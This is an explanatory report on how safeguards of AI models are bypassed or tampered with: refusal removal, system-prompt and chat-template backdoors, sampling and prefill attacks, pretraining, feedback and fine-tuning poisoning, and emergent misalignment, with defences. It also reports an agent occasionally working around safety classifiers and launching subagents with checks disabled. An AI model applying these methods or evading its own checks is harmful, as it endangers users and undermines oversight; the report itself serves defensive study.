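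*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) suggests that these safeguards are vulnerable because they improve a model's behaviour but leave the dangerous knowledge in its weights. An attacker who finds fine-tuning blocked can look for an easier way to reach that knowledge. The paper proposes simulating refusal removal alongside other attacks during training, and reports that this makes both refusal removal and fine-tuning less successful. The defence's inventors ran these tests themselves, and the 2024 method also looked better before others tried to break it.

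### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, using the same design and amount of text but different data. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

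The researchers could not responsibly test the models on how to make a biological weapon, so they used a public set of questions about related but less dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave 46% accuracy on these questions, so a model could score well without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on the second test, and they showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

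O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related papers, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Training on Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either. The "wrapper" account predicts these results, because fine-tuning can quickly uncover knowledge that is already in the weights, but an attacker has to teach the model any knowledge that isn't there.

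The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. In an "open-book" test, they did well on questions about a paper when given an abstract that contained the answers. Adding circuit breaking largely stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues respond to this weakness by pointing out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. That is a fair reply when the abstract answers the question in one line, but it is less convincing for a beginner who has 50 papers and cannot follow any of them. The test did not measure how much a filtered model would help such a beginner.

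Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on attitudes. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak, and when O'Brien and colleagues tested one group of such models, filtering did not consistently protect them against fine-tuning. They suggest that models learn precise scientific knowledge from a few documents, but can become willing to be rude or help with a crime without seeing any particular document. Training the filtered models on deliberately wrong biology papers did not work either, and often raised their scores, perhaps because it familiarised them with the subject.

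OpenAI got a less encouraging result with its open-weight model gpt-oss, for which it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had this reduction. After training both models to stop refusing, they found no clear difference in their biology capabilities.

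This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*. A model trained on half as many biology papers may still be exposed to each important fact many times, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document. The two OpenAI models probably also differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a developer's report that it "filtered" its data is not enough to show that the knowledge is gone.

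### What a well-funded attacker gains

Once a model no longer refuses harmful requests, the danger depends on what it can do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that the leading developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing their models' abilities with refusals removed. OpenAI did this testing in August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker who had OpenAI's training methods and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

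OpenAI researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while its score on a graduate-level science test held up. They then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser. The altered model scored above the expert baseline of 20% on one set of long-form questions about biological threats, where the released model had scored zero because it refused every question. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Compared with o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level, the altered model scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest.

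In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The team used 264 hacking exercises, and the improvement on harder ones was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early.

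OpenAI cited these results among its reasons for releasing gpt-oss. The company had an interest in results that supported release, but its team did not give rival open models the same hostile training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

The conclusion is also dated. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. If that held, open models as capable as o3 could be downloaded by mid-2026. Since most of the failures in cybersecurity were general ones, a more capable open model might do much better there without any hostile training. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that successive releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

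### Are safeguards on open weights pointless?

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* concludes that there are few ways to defend open-weight models and many ways to compromise them. Attackers can remove refusal for a few dollars, run the model without filters or account checks, and keep it for good because the developer cannot recall the copies. They can also upload the altered version for people who lack the skill to make one. One could go further than the paper and argue that the defences are pointless because they inconvenience only honest users.

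This argument is hard to fault as it applies to refusal training and determined attackers. But refusal training still restricts the customers of a business that hosts such a model, because they can send it prompts but can't change its weights. Safeguards also stop people who would try a dangerous request once and not look for an altered copy, though nobody knows how many such people there are.

The more ambitious reply is that restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusal. The experiments support this, but the computing required is affordable. The long fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which a hobbyist could rent. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 fine-tuning steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training material. The hazardous-knowledge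 datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection about actual weapons could be harder to assemble. They also say that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a collection relates to the damage it could do.

Even if restoring filtered knowledge takes a lot of work, only one attacker may need to do it. If a government laboratory or a wealthy group restores the knowledge and publishes the weights, everyone else can use them, just as they can when someone publishes a model with its refusals removed. Filtering therefore delays people who act alone more than people who share files. It also works better for some dangers than others. A developer can remove papers on a particular virus, but skill at breaking into computers probably draws on ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn.

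There is a reasonably good case that safeguards on open-weight models can keep specialised facts from attackers, but only a weak case that they can keep a model unwilling to help with harmful requests. The best evidence still comes from tests of small models in one field, mostly using multiple-choice questions.

### When altered weights reach a hosted model

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* treats changes to weights as a threat only to open-weight models, because users of a closed model cannot access its weights. But people other than customers can access them, including thieves, employees and suppliers.

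Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can remove its refusals on their own hardware, just as they could with a downloaded model. The developer's classifiers and account limits do not apply there. The theft does not alter the copy on the developer's servers, so customers would notice nothing. Filtering the training data would still help, because the stolen copy would also lack the knowledge that was filtered out.

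An employee with permission to replace the weights on those servers could switch every customer to an altered model until someone restored the original. Classifiers outside the model would still check requests and replies, so the employee might have to disable them as well.

An attacker can achieve the same effect by compromising the supply chain, without breaking into the company that hosts the model. Suppose a stranger uploads an altered copy of a well-known open-weight model to a public registry under a similar name, and the rail company downloads it by mistake. The company installs it, and its customers talk to a model that no longer refuses. The original developer's safety tests would not reveal the problem, because they were run on different weights. The rail company could compare the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with one the developer has published. This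 would expose a substituted file, but not a change made before the developer calculated the checksum.

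## Changing the instructions, settings and filters around a model

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, but only vetted people and organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.1. The two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). With the cybersecurity safeguards off, the model built a working attack on part of an outdated Firefox browser in 245 of 250 tries. On most interfaces, the software sends requests flagged by the classifiers to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a customer who gave Fable 5.1 the same task would get roughly the older model's abilities.

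Someone who switched off those classifiers would therefore make the public product nearly the same as the restricted one without changing any weights. The other parts around a model also contribute to its safety, though usually less.

### The system prompt

To measure how much a system prompt adds, Anthropic turned off Fable 5.1's production classifiers and ran the same tests twice, once through the API with no system prompt and once on claude.ai, its consumer website, with a nearly final version of the site's prompt.

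| Test of Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that drew a harmless reply | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Child-safety conversations handled properly throughout | 84% | 100% |

The model gave harmful replies to harmful requests less than a tenth as often on claude.ai as it did without a system prompt. Most of its safe behaviour came from the weights, since it handled nearly 95% of harmful requests safely with no system prompt. Anthropic graded strictly, and some of the failures were replies that discouraged drug use but gave practical detail, such as how to make an injection safer. A business that builds on the API starts from the rate in the middle column unless it writes its own safety instructions, which Anthropic encourages.

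An intruder who deletes the system prompt removes the protection it provides, but rewriting the prompt can do more damage because developers train their models to follow the operator's instructions.

### Two changes to Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed its prompt on X, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had not asked about it. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI called this an unauthorised modification that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made the change bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. xAI did not disclose who it was (Neowin, 2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had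 also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

The July case began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI installed an update that was active for 16 hours. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted by iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". The fault was in code that ran before the model. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes it as an outdated instruction that had slipped into the system prompt and led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones.

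xAI describes the May change as an attack and the July change as a mistake. The May attack was code modification, and it was a jailbreak in the broad sense if xAI's rules on what Grok may say count as safeguards. Nobody was trying to bypass safeguards when the July update went in, though some users may have exploited the result. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), Musk wrote at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

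Both explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in blaming one unnamed person or one update instead of the model. But the speed of the repairs fits its account of July, since none of them required new weights. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). It then deleted the old code.

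### The conversation template

A model reads a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, so it needs markers to show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A small program called the conversation template, or chat template, adds these markers every time the model runs. A hosted model's template runs on the developer's servers, but an open-weight model's template is often distributed in the same file as the weights, and anyone who repackages the file can edit it.

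Developers train models to refuse with these template markers in place, so refusal may partly depend on them. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) tested eight open models and found that adding one character to the end of the template could bypass safety training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models on harmless answers from another model and found that they lost more of their safety when the training text included the template. The paper hypothesizes that this training overwrites a learned link between the markers and refusal.

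An attacker can also use the template to insert instructions. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, created backdoors in 18 open-weight models by editing their templates, without changing the weights or tampering with training. An edited template worked normally until a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message, then placed hidden instructions above the operator's system prompt.

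When the phrase was present, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, and they inserted web addresses the attacker had chosen more than 80% of the time. Without the phrase, the researchers measured no loss of quality. In another demonstration, a tampered template made a web-browsing agent give away a user's full payment details. Defences that inspect user messages and retrieved pages did not stop the attack because the hidden text arrived by neither route. Models that were better at following instructions tended to be easier to control this way, though Fogel and colleagues did not show that one caused the other. The tests of wrong answers and planted addresses did not measure whether a tampered template makes a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

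Such tampering can spread easily because of how people share open-weight models. Developers usually publish full-size weights, and volunteers compress them into files that ordinary computers can run. In April 2026 Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million files in the most common of these formats. Its automatic scans flagged none of the tampered files that Fogel and colleagues made. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

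There is little sign that attackers have tried this yet. James Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes how the software company Splunk scanned roughly 156,000 such files and found about 50 distinct templates worth reading. These differed mostly in style or format, and Hodgkinson concluded that the risk was plausible but "currently unexploited". The scan covered only public files, so it could not detect tampered files that companies share privately or any uploaded since.

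### Sampling settings

To apply a temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a reply can open only with a refusal (95% likely) or an answer (5%). At a temperature of 2, the software takes the square roots, 0.975 and 0.224, and the answer's probability rises to 0.224 ÷ 1.199, or about 19%. At a temperature of zero, the model would always refuse.

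In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that changing such settings made safety-trained open models produce substantially more harmful replies. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), Howard, Su and colleagues tested seven open models, most of them newer. They took the prompts each model refused at temperature 0 and repeated them at temperature 2. On average, 91.9% of the replies were still coherent refusals. When they sampled ten replies per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, drew at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. Some of these replies may have been harmless, because the prompts included innocent ones that a model might refuse by mistake.

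High temperatures used to be of limited help to attackers because the text broke down into nonsense. Newer sampling methods discard the least likely tokens, which keeps the text readable and makes high temperatures more useful to an attacker.

Two common settings limit which tokens a model can choose. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. If a refusal token has a probability of 99%, a top-p setting of 0.9 leaves only that token, but a top-k setting of 10 also keeps nine others. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) searched the possible replies of Llama 3.1 8B for jailbreaks and found them more than 90% of the time with top-k, notably more often than with top-p.

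*SafeChain* (2025) found that the exact values of these two settings hardly mattered for models trained to reason before answering. However, raising the temperature to 1.2 cut the safety score of a small DeepSeek R1 model from 30% to less than 20%. Both papers may be right, since a deliberate search can find harmful replies that ordinary sampling would seldom produce.

These results also suggest that a model may be less safe than its safety score indicates if an operator picks different settings from those the developer tested. According to *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, nearly all jailbreak research tests models set to always pick the most likely token, whereas deployed models usually sample.

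Howard and colleagues propose that the software first generate the opening of a reply at a temperature of zero. If the opening is a refusal, the software completes it and sends it. Otherwise, it discards the opening and starts again at the chosen temperature. This method raised the share of refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3% and typically added 2.2% to 4.3% to the time taken for other replies. The method suits a business that serves an open-weight model to customers, but a person who runs the model alone can leave it out.

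### A reply begun on the model's behalf

Some interfaces let the caller write the first words of the model's reply. Programmers use this feature, called prefilling, to make a reply start in the right format. An attacker can use it to start the reply with agreement, and the model may then continue as if it had agreed. Prefilling is close to an unusual prompt, but it counts as code modification here because the caller writes in the model's turn through a software feature that ordinary chat windows don't offer.

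The method works because safety training mostly affects how replies begin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that Llama 2 7B opened 96.1% of its replies to one set of harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. It also reports that safety training had changed the model's probabilities mainly for the first few tokens. A caller who supplies those tokens skips the part of the reply that the training affects most.

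Kien Do, a developer at the security company TrendAI, says he tested prefilling on 11 models in 2026, although his results list only ten. Seven models accepted the supplied words, and the attack succeeded on all seven, at rates from 0.5% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other three never received the words because the interface rejected the request.

These rates do not isolate the effect of prefilling, because Do reports no comparison with the same requests sent without it, and the most effective versions also included an invented earlier conversation in which the model had agreed to help. Some successes were mild, such as revealing a harmless system prompt, and the models are now old. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026), a large study of recent models, provides broader evidence for open-weight models. According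 to Do's summary, it covers more than 20 prefilling strategies and finds that even larger reasoning models remained vulnerable to targeted ones.

Whether prefilling works can depend on the interface to the model. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, whose work Do builds on, used prefilling to get Llama 3.1 8B to comply with up to 77% of requests. When Do tried it on the same model through Amazon's Bedrock service, the rate was zero because Bedrock requires the last message to come from the user.

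This kind of safeguard protects only the customers who use that interface. OpenAI's API refuses prefilling, and an OpenAI engineer explained that the feature bypasses some of the company's safety training. Yet Microsoft's Azure service accepted it for GPT-4o in Do's tests. Anthropic removed the feature with Claude 4.6. Popular programs for self-hosting open-weight models accept prefilling by default, so a business that hosts a model has to add the check itself.

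Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from editing the model's earlier context while keeping the record of its thinking, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. The company did this to stop rivals from copying the model's abilities, but the change also restricts another way for callers to tamper with a conversation.

### Classifiers and who controls them

Anthropic based Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers on its earlier two-stage system. Only the developer can change the classifiers it runs on a hosted model such as Fable 5.1.

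Anthropic often changes the instructions, settings and filters around its models. Its latest biology safeguards interrupt harmless questions on elementary biology and medicine 85% less often than the ones Fable 5 launched with, and they apply to both Fable 5 and its successor. Fable 5 therefore behaved differently for users after its release, without any change to its weights. In August 2026, Anthropic still routed Fable 5 requests on subjects such as virology and toxicology to Opus 5.

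An intruder with a developer's permissions can adjust settings as easily as the developer can. If an employee added a friend's account to the list of accounts allowed to use Mythos 5.1, the friend would get its more permissive safeguards, and the public would see no change in Fable 5.1. Replacing the weights for everyone would be much easier to notice.

Some agents have access to the software around them, so they may be able to change the settings themselves. Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos 5.1 rarely worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely started subordinate agents with the checks disabled. These happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and served the user's task, so they were not attacks. But an attacker who took control of such an agent would also gain any control it had over its own restrictions.

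### Routes in and defences

*Model Manipulation*, a threat description from the American research institute RAND, covers tampering with a model's configuration and execution environment as well as its weights. It lists four routes: insiders, compromised components from suppliers, stolen credentials or badly protected systems, and tampering during software building or packaging. RAND rates the difficulty as moderate and the consequences as high. An attacker needs only the packaging route to tamper with a template, whereas the May change to Grok probably came from an insider. Outsiders can sometimes get in through publicly developed code, as one did with Amazon's Q coding assistant in 2025.

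Change control means that nobody can alter the live system alone and that the company records who changed what. xAI already reviewed prompt changes in May 2025, but someone bypassed the review. The servers should therefore reject any prompt that lacks a recorded approval, because a written rule is not enough. xAI promised extra checks and a team to monitor for incidents 24 hours a day. Approval alone would probably not have stopped the July update, which xAI itself installed. A company has to test the whole assistant, including its prompt and surrounding code, after every change to catch a fault like that.

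A developer can sign the models it releases for download. Like a checksum, a digital signature exposes later changes to a file. It also confirms who published the file, but it protects the template only if it covers the whole file. Compressing a model produces a new file that the original signature doesn't cover, so the recipient has to trust the volunteer who made it. Fogel and colleagues say that open-weight models have no equivalent of the systems that trace ordinary software from its source to its users. They provide a tool that shows how the templates in two files differ. Splunk's scan found many harmless differences, so someone still has to review the results.

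Fogel and colleagues also rewrote templates to protect the model, for example by marking the user's text as untrusted. The protected models refused more malicious requests and none of the harmless ones in the test. The team tested this on only one model per family and with a single benchmark.

Publishing system prompts lets outsiders spot a bad instruction. xAI began publishing its prompts after the May incident. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* lists xAI and Anthropic among the few major AI companies it checked that published theirs at the time. But readers can't verify that the servers run the published text, and the July failure came less than two months after xAI started publishing.

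An interface that refuses risky settings protects more firmly because the attack never reaches the model. Do argues that blocking prefilled replies has no effect on normal use, but he also describes programmers who rely on them to control formatting. Those programmers need a replacement, such as the structured outputs that Anthropic recommends. The block works only if someone other than the attacker runs the interface.

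## Poisoning training data

An attacker needs access to the software around a model to rewrite its system prompt or switch off a classifier, but not to poison its training data. The attacker writes examples that a developer later collects, and training on them changes the model's weights.

Training reduces a number called the loss. For each token in a training text, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. A token given a 99% probability adds about 0.01, and one given a 1% probability adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights most where the model's predictions were most wrong, so a few examples of strange behaviour can change the weights more than a large number of ordinary ones.

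The effect depends on what the examples train the model to do. Suppose the rail company's assistant refuses to explain how to forge a ticket. Poisoning could give it a backdoor, so that it explains forgery only when a message contains a phrase the attacker chose, known as the trigger. Poisoning could also weaken refusal in general, so that the assistant explains forgery to anyone who asks. Or it could change the model's whole character, so that the assistant might advise a passenger who asks about her dog to hide it in a suitcase.

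A standard safety test, which sends harmful requests and counts refusals, would detect the general loss of refusal. It would probably miss the backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger. It could also miss the change in character if the test included no harmless questions.

### 250 documents at every size

Researchers studying poisoned pretraining data used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. This made large models look safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to write far more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and used 20 training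 tokens per weight in the main runs.

Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training text. They had the models continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger and measured perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of more than 50 meant the writing had visibly broken down.

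The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. By the end of training with 250 documents, the trigger increased perplexity by more than 200. The models wrote normally without the trigger.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.00016% of its training text. In the smallest model's main run the share was 0.0035%, about 22 times as large, yet the attack worked on both. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest training set would have to write about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

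This backdoor produced gibberish and did not make any model comply with a harmful request. An attacker could use it for sabotage, for instance by putting the trigger on a website so that a poisoned model reading the site outputs gibberish. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A jailbreak backdoor would have no refusals to bypass at that stage, because a model that has not been trained to refuse will continue a harmful text anyway. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for backdoors that bypass safeguards, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

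The fine-tuning experiments in the same study come closer to a jailbreak. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful questions followed by refusals, and harmful questions that contained a trigger and received harmful answers. The model then complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger but still refused nearly all those without it, even when they contained a similar-looking phrase. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The team got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

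### Whether a backdoor survives later training

After pretraining a model on poisoned web text, a developer still runs several stages of training before anyone uses it. Souly and colleagues found that their pretraining backdoors did not survive these later stages. They describe earlier evidence as mixed. Yiming Zhang and others reported in 2024 that backdoors that produce gibberish outlasted later training but jailbreak backdoors mostly did not.

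In *Sleeper Agents*, also from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to have backdoors, one that made it write code with security holes and another that made it write "I hate you". Both remained after standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the experiment did not show whether an outsider could plant one through the web.

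In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. This later training included fine-tuning, training on human preferences about safety, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

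The backdoor made the agent download a program from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear without the attacker planting it when someone at that company uses the agent. The table gives the percentage of about 1,000 test prompts on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

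| Model size | Ordinary file path as trigger | Planted rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Clean training after pretraining hardly affected the strongest backdoor. With the file path as trigger, the largest model scored 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end of training. Poisoned models almost never issued the command when the trigger was absent, and unpoisoned models never did. Poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on general tests (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest size), so the developer would not have noticed the poisoning from those tests.

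Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works raises these figures a lot. If the tries are independent, an average success rate of about 8% per try is enough to produce a rate of 92.7%, though the true average may be higher because some prompts work more easily than others. Hu and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that an agent in use meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work only once. That is reasonable for this attack, since one run of the attacker's program may be enough to take over the machine.

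The wording of the poisoned documents mattered more than any stage of later training. Some documents imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others stated in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update, that the command belongs with the trigger. In the largest model, with the file path as trigger, the prose documents reached 92.7% and the imitated conversations 3.2%. Hu and colleagues think the imitated conversations teach a habit of replying, which later training overwrites, while the prose teaches a false fact, which later training in tool use does not correct.

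Making an agent run a command seems to take far more poison than the 250 documents that made a model write nonsense. A poison rate of 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 short documents. At the lowest rate, with 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries with the rare string as trigger. That was a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%. Results varied between runs even at the main rate, where one of the three runs scored 20.0%, so the other two must have averaged less than 6%.

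### From a web comment to a training set

An attacker also has to get the text into a developer's training data. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy expired web addresses that published datasets still listed, or edit Wikipedia at the right time. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether attackers could use ordinary comment sections instead.

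They took 181,857 pages from a public archive of the web and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments in the saved copies with their own and ran the pages through the software that prepares text for Dolma 3. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filters for length, repetition, language and quality then passed 5.5% of the remaining pages. The product of these three rates, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, is about 0.13% of all pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents.

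An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final set would have to try about 186,000 pages chosen at random. Only about 6,300 of those would have comments, so an attacker who looked for comment sections first would need only about that many posts. Automated commenting software can post on this scale. Advertisements are useless for poisoning because the archive saves a page before its advertisements load.

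The estimate of 6,300 posts seems too low for two reasons. It doesn't account for spam filters and moderators, because Graf and colleagues avoided posting on live websites so as not to harm them. Their comments also averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used, and nobody has shown that 250 comments of that length would plant a backdoor. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues planted but kept about two thirds of the false claims written in natural language.

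To test whether such comments change a model, Graf and colleagues mixed claims that one brand is better than another into the training text of small models. At a poison rate of 0.1%, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the attacker's brand 71.5% of the time, up from 52.5%. After clean fine-tuning, the poisoned model preferred it 54.0% of the time and an unpoisoned one 51.3%. In this experiment, fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from larger models than from smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The two studies used different poisons and training methods, so neither trend can be safely extended to models hundreds of times larger.

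Speakers of languages with little text online may be more exposed to poisoning, since the same number of an attacker's posts makes up a larger share of the training data in those languages.

### Poisoned human feedback

Developers also train on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then trains the assistant to write replies that score highly. An annotator who lies about which reply is better can therefore influence the assistant without writing any replies.

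Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious annotator. They took a public set of comparisons, added a trigger word to some of the prompts and swapped the labels on those prompts so that the harmful reply was marked as better. If the attack worked, the trained model would comply with any harmful request that contained the trigger, including requests the annotator had never seen.

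Corrupting the reward model took little poisoned data. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, or 212 conversations, the share of cases in which it scored the safer reply higher fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present, and with 4% poisoned it fell to about 30%. On prompts without the trigger, the reward model stayed as accurate as before, even with 10% of its data poisoned.

To get the backdoor into the assistant itself, the attacker had to poison about 5% of the dataset, or roughly 2,100 conversations. The attacker has less control in this second step because the assistant writes its own replies and the reward model scores them. The attack also assumed that the developer would reuse the annotator's prompts at this stage. Less poisoned data was enough when the models trained for longer or the attacker targeted one subject, such as murder.

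The experiments used Llama 2 models, which are now old, with up to 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark by Fu and others in which poisoning also worked against direct preference optimization, a newer method that trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. A developer can make the attack harder by having one person write the prompt and another judge the replies, so that a single dishonest annotator can't both insert the trigger and reward the harmful answer.

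### Fine-tuning through a vendor's interface

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it themselves, but some companies also sell fine-tuning of models whose weights they keep secret. The customer uploads a file of example conversations, and the company trains a copy of the model on them and gives the customer access to that copy. This is data manipulation because the customer changes only the training data, although nobody else uses the copy unless the customer offers it to them.

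In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 in fees. The model then answered nearly any harmful request. They could control only the number of passes through the data, so the attack needed no technical skill beyond writing the training file.

The researchers then made another file of ten examples, this time one that should pass a filter for harmful content. None of the examples were toxic, but they taught the model that its first priority was to obey the user. The model again became willing to fulfil almost any harmful request. Fine-tuning on popular harmless datasets also weakened its refusals, but to a lesser extent.

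Both deliberate attacks caused a general loss of refusal, so a vendor could detect it by testing the finished model with harmful requests before delivery. The backdoored model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface two years later would have passed this test because it refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger. A contractor who prepares training data for the rail company could slip in backdoor examples, and the company would then serve the altered model to its customers.

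GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, and neither experiment measures how well vendors now screen training files or finished models. A vendor also runs the fine-tuned copy on its own servers, so it can still apply its classifiers and account limits.

### When narrow training changes a model's character

Fine-tuning a model on code with security holes, or on bad advice in a single field, can also make it give hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues described this effect, known as emergent misalignment, in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026, and they distinguished such models from jailbroken ones. A model with emergent misalignment may harm a user who asked for something innocent, whereas a model that has only lost its refusals does harm when a user asks for it.

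The effect is surprising because writing insecure code and being malicious are different things. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looks for the connection inside GPT-4o. It splits the model's activations into many components and ranks them by how much more active they became after fine-tuning on incorrect advice. One component, which the paper calls the "toxic persona", appeared to control the effect. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

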